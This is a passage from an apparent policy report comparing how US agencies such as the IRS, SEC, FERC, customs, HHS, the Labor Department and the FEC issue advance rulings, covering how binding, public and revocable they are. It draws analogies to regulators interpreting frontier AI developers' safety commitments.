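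Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Issues PLR Revoking Investment Tax Credit Ruling on Accounting Method Changes* (2026) said the purpose was to protect the taxpayer's reliance. This is probably right, but the IRS listed the conditions for protection without explaining how the group had met them. One condition is that the ruling concerned a proposed transaction, but by 2019 the equipment was already running and the group had filed its accounting change. The IRS may have treated the amended return as the proposed transaction, or it may have granted protection without strictly requiring that condition.

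The decision may also have cost the IRS little revenue. Even a retroactive revocation affects only years that the IRS can still reopen, and more than six years had passed since the ruling. So the decision shows that the IRS can change its mind and still protect a taxpayer who relied on a ruling, but it isn't strong evidence of what the IRS would do if a large, recent tax bill were at stake.

In a 2016 ruling, the IRS gave another taxpayer an extra 120 days to make a tax election it had missed. The IRS (2019) revoked that ruling in March 2019, noting that its conclusions had depended on information from the taxpayer's representative. The emphasis on that information suggests that the IRS revoked the ruling because of a factual problem. Ezel's *IRS retroactively revoked late section 754 election relief*, which reproduces the revocation letter, describes the revocation as retroactive.

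### Closing agreements

A taxpayer that wants more certainty can ask for a closing agreement, either with a letter ruling or instead of one. Under section 7121 of the tax code, the agreement is final on a specific issue or liability unless someone can show fraud, malfeasance or misrepresentation of a material fact.

If the solar group had signed a closing agreement covering its credits, the IRS could not have undone it merely by reconsidering its position. But the group could not have reopened the question either, even if a later court decision had suggested that it deserved a larger credit. A letter ruling is weaker, but it leaves both sides more room to correct a mistake.

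Taxpayers can't insist on a closing agreement. The IRS may enter into one when it is useful to settle a matter permanently, or when the taxpayer has good reasons and the agreement won't harm the government's interests. Sometimes the IRS asks for one as a condition of issuing a ruling.

### Answering one narrow question

A large corporate transaction can raise dozens of tax questions, but only one of them may be difficult. Between 2013 and 2023, the IRS would rule on only the "significant issues" in several kinds of corporate transaction, including mergers and spin-offs. It ended this practice in 2024. Taxpayers and their advisers then commented on how long requests took and how much they covered, and recommended bringing the narrower rulings back. The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2026-21* (2026) restored them for requests after 5 May 2026.

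A significant issue is a legal question that published law doesn't clearly answer and that must be resolved to determine some part of the transaction's tax treatment. The taxpayer has to state the question as narrowly as possible, identify the closest legal authorities, and explain why they don't resolve it.

Suppose a company plans to spin off a subsidiary and worries about section 355(e), which can make a spin-off taxable if it is part of a plan for someone to take over either company. Under the restored programme, the company can ask about that provision alone. It states that, to the best of its knowledge, the spin-off meets the other requirements, and the IRS doesn't decide whether this is true. In the ruling, the IRS must state that it expresses no opinion on the overall tax consequences or on any issue it has not specifically addressed.

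A frontier developer would probably most want to copy this part of the IRS system. An authority could interpret a single word in a safety framework, such as "release", without deciding whether the model was safe. The disclaimer would matter a great deal, because people might otherwise treat a favourable letter as government approval of the model.

Even if a taxpayer asks a narrow question, the IRS reserves the right to rule on any other issue related to the transaction, and that ruling may be unfavorable. A company that suspects a second weakness in its plan might therefore prefer not to request a ruling on the first.

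### What the taxpayer gives up

In exchange for a stronger promise, the taxpayer shows its contracts and reasoning to the agency that may later audit it, and one of its officers takes personal responsibility for the facts. Section 6110 of the tax code also makes the text of rulings public, after the IRS removes identifying details. The company loses some flexibility too, since it could lose the protection if the deal changes substantially after the ruling.

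For many taxpayers this is a good trade, because normally only the IRS can claim the federal tax in question. If the IRS honors the ruling, most of the legal risk disappears. An equally firm promise from California's Attorney General about SB 53 would protect a developer less, because others could still sue.

Honouring a mistaken ruling also harms the public. In tax, the harm is mostly lost revenue. A mistaken reading of a safety commitment could leave a dangerous model in use, so an authority would need the power to withdraw the reading quickly. A rule like the IRS's would allow this without penalising the developer for its earlier good-faith actions, though it could not undo any harm the model had already caused.

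## Which other agencies give advance rulings, and how firmly do they bind themselves?

An IRS ruling binds the agency's own examiners, which gives a taxpayer most of the protection it needs. Other federal agencies give weaker or stronger assurances. A letter from the energy regulator's staff binds nobody. An opinion from the Labor Department can defeat a lawsuit brought by people who had no part in requesting the opinion.

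### Staff advice on energy and exports

In August 2005 Congress set the maximum penalty under the main federal energy statutes at $1 million per violation per day. Energy companies were already complaining that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's (FERC) market rules were vague, and some suggested no-action letters like the SEC's. FERC introduced them that November for only a few sets of rules, and later extended them to more.

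FERC's General Counsel, or a designee, can answer that staff will not recommend enforcement, will not recommend it if the company meets stated conditions, or may recommend it. The General Counsel consults experts in several offices, and FERC told companies to treat the answer as "a consensus view of the Commission staff." This is slightly better than what DoubleZero got, because its letter came from one SEC division and a different division brings enforcement cases.

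The General Counsel's answers "will not bind the Commission", and courts cannot review them. The General Counsel also decides whether and when to reply. A company that wants a binding answer has to petition the commissioners for a declaratory order, a formal decision on how the law applies.

AI companies can already use a similar procedure at the Commerce Department, but only for export law. Under section 748.3 of the export regulations, an exporter can ask the department's Bureau of Industry and Security for the control number of its chip, software or technical data. The number helps determine which destinations require a licence. The exporter can also ask for an advisory opinion on whether a particular sale needs a licence and is likely to get one.

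A favourable opinion does not oblige the Bureau to grant the licence later, and a classification does not stop the State Department from treating the same item as a military article under its own rules. The Bureau interprets categories that the government itself wrote, an advantage that a reader of safety frameworks would lack.

### A presumption in bribery cases

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act bars companies from bribing foreign officials to win business. A company unsure about a planned payment can ask the Attorney General whether the payment conforms with the government's "present enforcement policy". The Department of Justice's *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Opinion Procedure* limits these requests to specific future conduct and excludes hypothetical questions. eCFR's *Submission requirements* shows that the procedure was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026.

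Brasseur (2023) describes a typical request. A child welfare agency wanted to pay the expenses of two foreign officials coming to the United States to complete post-adoption checks. The question was whether these were reasonable, genuine expenses or something closer to a bribe. The department replied that it did not intend to take enforcement action.

If the government later sues over conduct it has approved, the court must apply "a rebuttable presumption" that the conduct was lawful, according to the regulation reproduced in Chan Robles' *Rebuttable presumption*. The government can rebut this by showing that a violation is more likely than not (a preponderance of the evidence). The court also considers whether the company gave accurate and complete information.

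The presumption probably adds less protection than it seems to, because the government already has to prove a violation, normally by a preponderance of the evidence in a civil case and beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal one. The practical protection is that prosecutors would have to explain to a judge why they were challenging conduct their own department had approved. The presumption also applies in "any action" under the bribery provisions, so it appears to cover a civil case brought by the SEC, even though the SEC took no part in the opinion.

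### The nuclear regulator's General Counsel

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a rule that looks much firmer. Unless the Commission specifically authorises otherwise in writing, only "a written interpretation by the General Counsel" binds it to a reading of its regulations. CustomsMobile's *Interpretations* reproduces the best-known version of this rule, section 50.3 of the nuclear regulations. An inspector can tell a reactor operator what a regulation means, but the commissioners can still disagree.

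The rule dates from 1947, but by 1999 the General Counsel and the office's predecessor had issued only four such opinions, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates* (2026). They reserved the opinions for major legal or policy questions. The General Counsel has issued none since, and the NRC has removed the four from its regulations as obsolete.

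*The Sunset Rule* (2025) gave this rule, and more than thirty similar provisions elsewhere in the NRC's regulations, an expiry date of 8 January 2027. The NRC can ask for public comment and then extend the date by up to five years. It received eleven comments on the whole package, and in *The Sunset Rule* (2026) it withdrew only an unrelated change about aircraft impacts. In June 2026 the expiry date was still in another provision with the same wording, which eCFR's *Interpretations* reproduces.

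One of the NRC's reasons was that few people used the rule. Another was serious doubt about whether its chief lawyer has the power to commit the commissioners to a reading of the law. The chief lawyer is an "inferior officer", meaning an official who works under the direction of more senior ones, in this case the commissioners. The worry is that the lawyer would be making a decision that belongs to them.

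Morgan Lewis points out that the NRC offered no analysis for this doubt. A reasonable reply to the NRC is that the commissioners chose to be bound and could change the rule whenever they liked, as they have now done. But if the NRC is right, an agency can't make its chief lawyer's letters binding merely by declaring that they are.

The same package ends a procedure in which NRC staff assessed a proposed reactor site before the company applied for a licence. The staff's report did not bind the Commission, and the NRC thought the procedure had little value now that companies can apply for an early site permit. Companies seem to have little use for a non-binding opinion when they can get a formal decision on the same question.

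### Customs rulings

Importers can find out what duty they will owe before they ship their goods. The duty depends on how US Customs and Border Protection classifies the goods, which the agency can settle in advance with a ruling letter. Under section 177.9 of the customs regulations, the letter is "binding on all Customs Service personnel" until the agency modifies or revokes it. A port officer who would have classified the goods differently must therefore follow the letter if the shipment matches the importer's description.

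Customs also has a harder time revoking a ruling than most agencies do. If the ruling has been in effect for at least 60 days, a federal statute requires customs to publish the proposed revocation and allow at least 30 days for comments. The revocation then takes effect 60 days after customs publishes its final decision. The IRS, by contrast, revoked its solar ruling with a letter to the taxpayer and almost no explanation.

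Courts can disagree with a customs ruling. In United States v. Mead Corporation (2001), an importer challenged a letter that classified its day planners as bound diaries, which made them subject to duty. The Supreme Court held that judges don't owe such letters the strong deference they then gave to many agency decisions, although they can give a letter weight if its reasoning is persuasive.

The Court also noted that customs offices were issuing 10,000 to 15,000 of these rulings a year. Unlike the four nuclear opinions, this volume shows that an agency can bind itself and still answer many questions. It probably helps that an importer can send in a sample of the product, which officers can compare with what arrives at the port.

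### Opinions that bind the health department

In 1996 Congress required the Department of Health and Human Services to tell companies in advance whether their arrangements would break certain laws on health care fraud. The most important of these laws makes it a crime to pay someone to buy or recommend something that a federal health programme pays for. The department's Inspector General issues these advance opinions in consultation with the Attorney General.

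Under the statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *Guidance regarding application of health care fraud and abuse sanctions*, each opinion "shall be binding as to the Secretary" who heads the department, and it also binds whoever requested it. The department must answer within 60 days and charge a fee equal to its costs. Congress first authorised the scheme for about four years, then removed the time limit in 2000.

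The statute also bars anyone from using a company's failure to ask for an opinion as evidence that it intended to break the law. This removes one worry about a voluntary system, that prosecutors will treat not asking as a sign of guilt. The protection does not extend to a company that asks, gets an adverse answer and goes ahead.

The Inspector General can't rule on some questions, including whether a price was fair market value, even though a dispute about kickbacks may depend on the answer. Congress let the department bind itself on the law but not on this important factual judgement. A frontier model's level of capability is arguably a similar judgement, and a legislature that wanted firm rulings on safety commitments could exclude it in the same way.

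The Inspector General's regulations also require that the arrangement already exist or that the parties genuinely intend to enter into it, and the opinion binds the department only on the requester's specific conduct (HHS Office of Inspector General, 1998). Oral advice on these subjects is never binding, and only those who joined the request can rely on the opinion, according to the February 2026 text on CustomsMobile.

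Another part of the department gives broader protection in its opinions on when doctors may refer Medicare patients to businesses in which they have a financial interest. A favourable opinion rules out sanctions against every party to the arrangement, including those who did not request the opinion, according to CustomsMobile's *Effect of an advisory opinion*. The department also won't pursue parties to another arrangement that it finds indistinguishable from the first in all material respects.

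In 2003 Congress considered going further and asked the GAO, its audit office, whether the department should issue binding opinions on Medicare regulations in general. The GAO looked at how other agencies did it and identified five factors that might help in designing a process, including coordination with other agencies that had a stake in the answer.

### How the Inspector General writes a conditional answer

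Medicare patients often pay part of a drug's price. If the manufacturer pays that share for them, they have less reason to choose a cheaper drug, and Medicare pays most of the bill. Manufacturers instead give money to charities that help patients. In 2006 one of these charities, Caring Voice Coalition, obtained Advisory Opinion 06-04 on whether its plan was lawful.

The charity certified that it would choose patients by financial need and that donors would not control how it spent their money. It also said it would not give donors data they could use to match their donations to sales of their own drugs. The Inspector General concluded that the arrangement could still involve an illegal payment if someone had the necessary intent, but said the office would not impose sanctions over it.

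The agency therefore promised not to punish the plan the charity had described, as long as the arrangement "in practice comports with the information provided", but it did not declare the plan lawful. Most of the conditions were the charity's statements about how it would behave, much like the Foundation's statements in the DoubleZero letter.

In November 2017 the Inspector General rescinded the opinion. The office found that the charity had given patient-specific data to one or more donors and had let donors influence how it defined the diseases it covered. Under its regulations, the office can rescind an opinion only when the requester has not fully and accurately disclosed the relevant facts, and the rescission cancels the opinion from the day it was issued. If the office decides that an opinion is no longer in the public interest, it can end the opinion from then on, and it won't proceed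 against a requester that promptly stops the activity in good faith.

A ruling on a safety commitment would probably need the same kind of condition. A developer might say that it will monitor every account with access to a model's most dangerous capabilities, and the authority might agree that this meets the commitment. If the developer later exempted its largest customers, the ruling should no longer protect it.

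### A defence against employees' lawsuits

The Labor Department's opinions on minimum wages and overtime give the strongest protection, because they can protect an employer in court even against a private plaintiff. Under section 259 of title 29 of the US Code, an employer has a complete defence if it relied in good faith on a written interpretation by the Administrator of the department's Wage and Hour Division and did what the interpretation allowed. The defence still holds if the Administrator later withdraws the interpretation or a court decides it was wrong.

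For example, in 2006 the Administrator wrote that typical mortgage loan officers were not entitled to overtime pay. The department reversed that position in 2010. In Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association (2015), the Supreme Court held that the department could do so without first asking for public comment, and pointed to section 259 as protection for employers that had relied on an earlier interpretation. A bank that had followed the 2006 letter could use the defence for those four years, but would have to follow the new interpretation afterwards.

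The employer has to prove that it acted in good faith and relied on the letter. A letter signed by a more junior official does not count, and the defence does not cover claims under state wage laws.

### What makes a ruling firm

| Device | Who signs | Whom it binds | Protection | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FERC no-action letter | General Counsel or designee | Nobody formally | Staff do not recommend enforcement | The Commission can act against it |
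| SEC no-action letter | Division staff | Nobody formally | Staff do not recommend enforcement | Staff can withdraw it |
| Commerce export classification | Bureau of Industry and Security | Not the State Department, and no promise of a licence | An official control number for the item | The item or the control list changes |
| Justice Department bribery opinion | Justice Department, for the Attorney General | Courts, through a presumption | Conduct is presumed lawful | The government rebuts the presumption |
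| Nuclear interpretation | NRC General Counsel | The Commission, if the rule is valid | The Commission accepts the reading | The rule expires in January 2027 unless extended |
| Customs ruling | Customs and Border Protection | All customs personnel | The stated duty treatment | Usually public notice, comments and a delay |
| IRS private letter ruling | Chief Counsel's lawyers | The IRS, ordinarily | The stated tax treatment | Normally prospective revocation if the taxpayer relied in good faith |
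| Inspector General opinion | Inspector General's office | The health department and the requester | No departmental sanctions | Prospective termination, or retroactive rescission for undisclosed facts |
| Labor Department opinion | Wage and Hour Administrator | Courts hearing federal wage claims | A complete defence | Withdrawal affects only later conduct |

A statute is the best foundation for a firm ruling. An agency that binds itself by regulation can later repeal the regulation, as the NRC is doing, but the health department must honour its opinions unless Congress changes the law. A statute also probably answers most of the NRC's doubt about its General Counsel, because the legislature would have decided that the opinion binds and a subordinate wouldn't have to claim that power.

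A senior official's signature helps when that official controls the people who might bring a case. FERC's General Counsel can speak for the staff but not for the commissioners. The Labor Department's Administrator can provide a defence in court only because Congress, by statute, made that particular official's written views a defence.

A defence in court matters most when other people can sue. Suppose a mistaken reading would cost a company $1 million in agency penalties and $4 million in private lawsuits. A no-action letter makes the penalty less likely but leaves the possible loss at $5 million. An opinion that binds only the agency reduces the possible loss to $4 million. An opinion that also gives the company a defence in court, as the Labor Department's can, could reduce it to nothing if the company can prove that it relied on the opinion.

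If the 2006 letter on loan officers was wrong, the defence stopped employees from recovering overtime pay they were owed. A complete defence for frontier AI developers might similarly stop people injured by a model from recovering damages, so a legislature should be much more cautious about giving developers that defence than about stopping the state from fining them.

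## Are rulings published, and what do they do to other parties?

The SEC and the IRS both publish the letters they send to companies, but being able to read a letter doesn't entitle others to rely on it. A taxpayer who copies a deal that the IRS approved for a rival gets no protection from the rival's ruling. But the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance rules, gives a political group that copies an approved activity the same protection as the group that asked for approval.

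Rulings also affect people who don't want to copy them. A lenient answer to one company can leave a competitor paying a tax that the company doesn't, or make it harder for shareholders to get a vote.

### A delay of up to 120 days at the SEC

Section 200.81 of the SEC's regulations (eCFR) requires the staff to make each request and reply available to anyone as soon as practicable after sending the reply. The requester can ask for confidential treatment and give its reasons. If the staff find this reasonable, they can withhold both letters for up to 120 days after the reply.

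If the staff refuse to delay publication, the requester has 30 days to withdraw its letter. If it withdraws, the staff send no answer, and the letter stays in the Commission's files, out of public view. A company can therefore find out whether it will get a delay before it accepts publication, but by then the agency has already read its letter.

The CFTC, which regulates trading in futures, has a similar rule with the same limit of 120 days.

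A four-month delay is enough for a company that needs secrecy only briefly, such as one preparing to launch a product, but it helps much less when the company's letter describes a lasting weakness. The SEC's rule only postpones publication and contains no procedure for removing names or sensitive details first.

### How the IRS lost its secret rulings

Until the 1970s the IRS kept its letter rulings from the general public. The organisation Tax Analysts and Advocates sued under the Freedom of Information Act for rulings that the IRS had given to mineral producers between 1968 and 1971. These producers could claim a tax deduction based on their income from mining, so its size depended on which processes counted as mining.

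The IRS argued that publishing its rulings would gravely damage the ruling system. In June 1973 Judge Robinson replied that publication would only let everyone see what a favoured few could already see (Tax Notes, 1973), and he ordered the IRS to disclose the rulings.

On appeal, the IRS argued that the rulings were part of companies' tax returns, which the law keeps confidential. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument in 1974 (published by Tax Notes as *FOIA Requires Disclosure of Letter Rulings*). The judges reasoned that taxpayers choose to request rulings but are legally required to file returns. They also relied on an earlier decision that the Freedom of Information Act condemns "secret law".

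But the D.C. Circuit let the IRS withhold technical advice memoranda, in which headquarters tells a local office how to treat a particular taxpayer's return, because they dealt directly with information from the return. The IRS could still ask the trial judge to let it withhold confidential commercial information.

D.D.C.'s *Tax Analysts & Advocates v. IRS* (1975) concerned only two letter rulings, but the court treated the case as opening unpublished letter rulings in general to the public. The judge postponed access while the IRS asked the Supreme Court to intervene. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the problem that November, recorded in the Senate Finance Committee's *Public Inspection of IRS Private Letter Rulings* (1975), and Congress added section 6110 to the tax code in October 1976.

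Section 6110 of the U.S. Code's tax title, *Public inspection of written determinations*, went further than the court had. It made technical advice memoranda public as well as rulings, along with the file behind each one, including the taxpayer's request and correspondence with the IRS.

Under the U.S. Code, the IRS must first delete names, addresses and other identifying details. An IRS manual tells staff to use symbols in place of dates that could identify the taxpayer. If the IRS misses the deadlines or fails to make the deletions, Treasury regulations allow a suit against it.

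The IRS withholds the requester's identity and publishes most of the rest of the ruling, while the SEC publishes everything, including the name, after a short wait. The IRS's method works best when many taxpayers could have made the same request. In an industry with few companies, such as frontier AI, readers could probably guess who had asked.

Some gaps remained after 1976. The IRS (2004) accepted that section 6110 covers letters refusing or revoking an organisation's tax exemption only after losing in court in 2003. In 1999 Congress excluded advance pricing agreements from the section. In these agreements, a multinational and the IRS settle how it will price dealings between its own subsidiaries. Those prices help determine how much profit each country can tax, so the exclusion covers some of the agreements that outsiders would most like to read.

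### What the Luxembourg leaks did

In November 2014 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published hundreds of secret tax rulings from Luxembourg. The accounting firm PwC had obtained them for more than 300 multinational companies, and a former employee had copied many of them. The rulings approved arrangements for routing profits through Luxembourg, in some cases at effective tax rates below 1%.

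Luxembourg's government replied that the rulings were legal, but this did little to calm people. Jean-Claude Juncker, Luxembourg's prime minister for most of the years involved, had become president of the European Commission only days earlier. Members of the European Parliament forced a vote on dismissing his Commission, which survived comfortably.

Anger at the secrecy of Luxembourg's tax rulings is hard to separate from anger at the low taxes, and people would probably have objected to the tax rates even if every ruling had been published. But secrecy made matters worse. Countries that were losing tax revenue could not object to rulings they had never seen, and the public could not tell a reasonable reading of Luxembourg's law from a favour to a large company, so even sound rulings looked like private deals.

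In 2015 EU governments agreed that their tax authorities would automatically send each other information about cross-border rulings, but the public still can't read that information.

### Copying someone else's approved plan

A company that reads a competitor's favourable ruling will want to do the same thing. Whether it can do so safely varies widely between agencies.

SEC staff sometimes let a party rely on a no-action letter issued to someone else, but that party has to judge for itself whether its circumstances are similar enough.

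The tax rule is stricter. Under section 6110(k)(3), nobody may use or cite a ruling as precedent, and the IRS repeats this warning where it lists the rulings. Even a taxpayer with identical facts has to request and pay for its own ruling. This lets IRS lawyers answer one taxpayer without first working out how the answer would affect thousands of others. A federal appeals court made much the same point in 1959, when it refused to hold the IRS to rulings the agency had given other people.

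The FEC gives other parties by far the most protection of the three. Under the U.S. Code's *Advisory opinions*, anyone can rely on an FEC opinion if their activity is "indistinguishable in all its material aspects" from the one the opinion describes. If they follow the opinion in good faith, they face no sanction under the campaign finance act or the tax provisions on public funding of presidential campaigns. The original 1974 law covered only the subject of an opinion, who was only presumed to have complied. In 1976, Congress replaced that presumption with full protection and extended it to others in the same position.

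The FEC can promise more because outsiders take part before it answers. It must publish each request and accept comments for ten days. According to the FEC's *The advisory opinion process*, it also publishes its draft answers, and the commissioners usually vote on them at an open meeting. At least four commissioners must agree. The requester can withdraw before the commissioners approve an opinion, but by then the public has already seen the request. A company with a trade secret would probably find this much harder to accept than a candidate asking about campaign expenses.

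The four-vote requirement has also stopped the FEC from issuing any opinions. It has had too few commissioners to do so since May 2025, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026). In April 2026, Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked whether she could spend campaign funds on childcare while she voted and attended hearings. An official replied the next day that the commission couldn't give opinions until it had enough members. After 19 months without a quorum, it still had only two of its six commissioners, according to UA.News' *US election commission without a quorum for 19 months*.

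If the FEC had been able to say yes to Luna, other members of Congress in the same position could have relied on the answer too. The vacancies therefore leave many more people without an answer than have asked for one. At the IRS, by contrast, a missing ruling mostly hurts the taxpayer who wanted it.

### The rival that had to keep paying

A company may badly need its competitor's ruling. In the early 1950s IBM and Remington Rand were the two competitors in large electronic computers in the United States, and both paid a 10% federal tax on sales and leases of "business machines". On 13 April 1955 Remington asked the IRS to rule that the tax didn't cover some of its computers. The IRS agreed by telegram two days later.

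IBM learned about the telegram from customers, according to the Court of Claims' decision in *International Business Machines Corporation v. the United States* (1965). In July it sent a letter marked "Urgent! Please Expedite", asking for the same ruling on a computer that was identical to Remington's in every significant respect.

The IRS didn't answer for more than two years. In November 1957 it told IBM that the computers were taxable and that it would refund nothing. A week later it revoked Remington's ruling, but only from 1 February 1958. It had already refunded Remington more than $86,000 for the years before the telegram, so Remington escaped the tax on these machines for just over six years. IBM sued to recover the roughly $13.3 million it had paid over about the same period.

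IBM conceded that its computers were business machines and that the tax covered them. It argued that the IRS had treated it unfairly by using its power to limit a ruling's effect to the future for Remington but not for IBM.

The majority agreed that this was an abuse of discretion. IBM didn't have to prove that it had lost sales, because paying a tax that its rival escaped was injury enough. But IBM had passed most of the tax on to its customers, so it could recover that part only with their consent. It collected 3,190 consents, covering more than $11 million.

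IBM won because it had promptly asked for its own ruling and was entitled to fair treatment when the answer came. The judges were careful not to say that IBM could rely on Remington's ruling.

Chief Judge Cowen dissented. He thought the IRS's delay was inexcusable. But he also thought that Congress had created the power to protect people who had acted on an earlier position, and that IBM hadn't shown it closed any sale in reliance on Remington's telegram. He added that the Senate had passed an amendment in 1956 allowing taxpayers to rely on unrevoked rulings issued to others, but the House had never acted on it.

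Cowen's reading of the legislative history is fairly persuasive, but under his approach the IRS could decide which of two competitors paid a tax merely by answering one company's letter and ignoring the other's.

Later judges have nonetheless moved towards his view. In two decisions the same year, the full Court of Claims rejected claims by taxpayers who had never asked for rulings themselves. In the Federal Circuit's *Florida Power & Light Company v. United States* (2004), an electric utility sought a refund of about $205,000 in tax on its trucks. It cited rulings that exempted other utilities, including one for trucks it called apparently indistinguishable from its own. The court denied the refund, again because the utility had never asked for a ruling. It added that the two 1965 decisions had effectively confined IBM's victory to its own facts.

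The IRS went further in its *Action on Decision* (2012), announcing that it would not follow the IBM decision even for a taxpayer that had applied for a ruling. Its main argument, a good one, is that if one mistaken ruling exempted everyone in a similar position, an official's error could in effect repeal a tax that Congress had passed. The remaining taxpayers, including those with no competitor that had received a favorable ruling, would bear the whole burden.

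The IRS can't overrule a court, and the Federal Circuit left open whether IBM's case is still good law. But a company in IBM's position today would have a weak claim. Its best protection is probably section 6110, which lets it read its rival's ruling, with the name removed, without waiting for customers to mention it. It can then ask early for the same treatment. Asking carries some risk, because IBM's request may have prompted the IRS to reconsider Remington's ruling, and both companies eventually paid.

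### The shareholders who lost a vote

In January 1991 the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel announced that it would no longer employ gay people, and it dismissed several workers. After protests and boycotts it dropped the policy, but it didn't rehire the workers. The New York City Employees' Retirement System (NYCERS), a pension fund that owned shares in the company, wanted shareholders to vote at the 1992 annual meeting on a proposal to expressly ban discrimination based on sexual orientation.

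An SEC rule required companies to include shareholders' proposals in the material they sent out before a meeting, unless a proposal dealt with "ordinary business operations". In 1976 the SEC had said that companies couldn't use this exception to leave out proposals with significant policy implications. Cracker Barrel asked the staff whether the SEC would take action if the company left the proposal out anyway. NYCERS knew about the request and sent a letter in reply. Investors who might have opposed DoubleZero's request couldn't do the same under section 200.81, because the staff publish a request only after answering it.

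In October 1992 the staff sided with Cracker Barrel and announced that from then on they would treat proposals about a company's employment policies as ordinary business, even when the proposals raised a social issue. The commissioners reviewed the decision and upheld it.

NYCERS and two other investors sued the SEC, arguing that it had adopted its 1976 position after public comment but replaced it without seeking comment again. In *New York City Emp. Retirement System v. SEC* (S.D.N.Y. 1994), Judge Kimba Wood agreed and barred the SEC from issuing letters that departed from the 1976 position until it had consulted the public.

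The Second Circuit reversed her decision a year later in *New York City Employees' Retirement System v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1995). The court reasoned that no-action letters don't oblige the SEC, the company or the courts to do anything: "In effect, they bind no one." It concluded that a statement with so little legal force didn't need public comment.

The judges added that the investors could instead sue Cracker Barrel and argue that the staff's new position was wrong. This is legally correct but rather hard on the investors, who would have to bring a separate case against each company that left out a proposal, probably in a hurry before its annual meeting. The company, meanwhile, would have little to fear from the SEC. The shareholders could not challenge the staff's promise directly because it was too weak to give Cracker Barrel firm protection.

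They did eventually get the old policy back. In 1998, after taking public comments, the SEC abandoned the Cracker Barrel position itself.

An FEC opinion is easier to challenge because it has more legal force. Unity08, a political group, sued over an unfavourable opinion, and the FEC argued that the courts could not review it. The D.C. Circuit (2010) noted the FEC's concession that refusing a favourable opinion had deprived the group of a legal defence, and went on to hear the case. If a legislature gave companies firm rulings on AI safety commitments, it should expect those refused a favourable ruling to sue.

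### What judges do with a letter

If NYCERS had sued Cracker Barrel, the judge would not have had to follow the staff's interpretation of the SEC's rule. According to the Second Circuit, a court treats a no-action letter as persuasive but gives it less deference than a formal rule or policy statement.

The court's own examples show a range of results:

- In 1986 a judge found that American Brands had probably broken the shareholder rule, and issued a preliminary injunction, although the staff had taken the company's side.
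- In 1992 a judge agreed with the staff about a proposal to Brunswick, but partly for reasons of his own.
- In 1981 a judge thought a shareholder of Fluor would be "hard pressed" to overcome the staff's view without some authority against it.

A letter therefore seems to matter most when there is little other law on the question. In those cases the staff are also most likely to be answering it for the first time, so judges should arguably be more careful with such a letter than with one that follows settled practice. In a 1998 *Cornell Law Review* article, the law professor Donna Nagy proposed a framework for judges' reliance on these letters.

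Private plaintiffs can still sue after a ruling or no-action letter. The SEC said in 1976 that a staff letter on a shareholder proposal doesn't affect a shareholder's right to sue the company. The FEC's protection is much stronger, but by statute it covers only sanctions under the campaign finance act and the two chapters of the tax code on public funding. A donor could still sue a campaign for fraud, for example.

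### When a higher authority disagrees

Apple's Irish tax rulings may be the most expensive failure of advance rulings so far. In 1991 and 2007, Irish tax officials accepted a method two Apple subsidiaries proposed for calculating their taxable profits in Ireland. It attributed most of their profits to "head offices" outside Ireland, which existed largely on paper, so the subsidiaries paid very little tax.

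EU law generally forbids member states to favour particular companies in ways that distort competition and trade. In 2016 the European Commission, which enforces this ban, concluded that the two rulings had given Apple illegal state aid. It ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion in unpaid tax for 2003 to 2014, plus interest. Apple and Ireland both challenged the decision, and a lower EU court annulled it in 2020. On 10 September 2024 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned that judgment and upheld the Commission's decision.

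Apple had followed the treatment that the Irish officials accepted, and Ireland defended the rulings to the end. An Irish promise to protect good-faith reliance, like the IRS's, would not have helped, because the objection came from the Commission. The result looks harsh, but if a national ruling could block the Commission, any government could use one to exempt a favoured company from EU law.

Apple's case is unusual because few regulators can order another authority to undo its ruling. More often, a second authority applies a different law to the same conduct, as the State Department can when the Commerce Department has already classified an exporter's product. Either way, before relying on a ruling, a company should find out who else could object and whether the issuing authority has any power over them.

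### Does publication turn an answer into law?

Before outsiders could read any of the IRS's private rulings, the agency kept those it thought had lasting "reference" value in a permanent file alongside court decisions. The file was arranged by section of the tax code and had a card index, as the 1974 opinion in Tax Notes describes. Staff could look up how the agency had answered a similar question before, but taxpayers couldn't. This history suggests that people are partly wrong when they worry, as they sometimes do, that publication turns an agency's private answers into general law that nobody properly adopted. Publication let outsiders see guidance that already existed inside the agency.

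Publishing a ruling doesn't have to give it wider force, either. When the IRS wants an answer to apply generally, it issues a separate document called a revenue ruling. Some revenue rulings begin as private letters. The IRS removes the identifying details and prints the conclusion in its official bulletin, and people may then use it as a precedent. The IRS wouldn't need this second step if publishing a private letter made it general law.

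FEC opinions come much closer to general law, because anyone in a materially identical position can rely on them. Congress evidently saw the risk that the FEC would use opinions to create new rules, so it required the FEC to propose any rule that isn't already in the statute as a regulation first.

The Cracker Barrel letter is the best example on the other side. In answering one restaurant chain, the staff announced how they would treat employment proposals at every company, without asking for public comment. Publication mattered because other companies had to know about the new position to act on it. But the letter had a general effect mainly because the staff wrote a general policy into it. A published letter confined to Cracker Barrel's proposal would have been far less useful to anyone else.

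Many letters have no such effect. The 1970 study for ACUS found that a large share of requests about share sales had little or no significance for interpreting the law, while a significant number raised important questions that deserved longer consideration. The staff answered those promptly and thoroughly, but according to the study, the SEC probably could not make the best use of them while it treated the process as a way of clearing individual sales. Lawyers will study any published answer for clues about the next case. An agency that doesn't want to make general policy this way can limit each answer to the requester's facts and save its broader views for a rule that everyone affected can comment on.

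## Why do companies often not ask, and agencies often not answer?

In 2007 US taxpayers took 30,869 disputes to court and another 79,479 to the IRS's own appeals office, but the IRS issued only 1,436 private letter rulings, down from 5,782 in 1981. *Resolving Legal Uncertainty* (Givati 2009) tries to explain why taxpayers so rarely used a procedure that tax scholars called indispensable. By 2005, 28 of the 30 OECD countries in one survey had such a procedure.

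The comparison is rough. Some of those disputes were about what a taxpayer had done, which a ruling wouldn't have settled. Givati also counted rulings rather than requests, and taxpayers withdraw some requests before the IRS rules. From 2002 to 2006, the IRS received an average of 1,652 requests a year and published 1,332 rulings, so taxpayers withdrew roughly one in five. But even 1,652 requests a year is small for a country the size of the United States.

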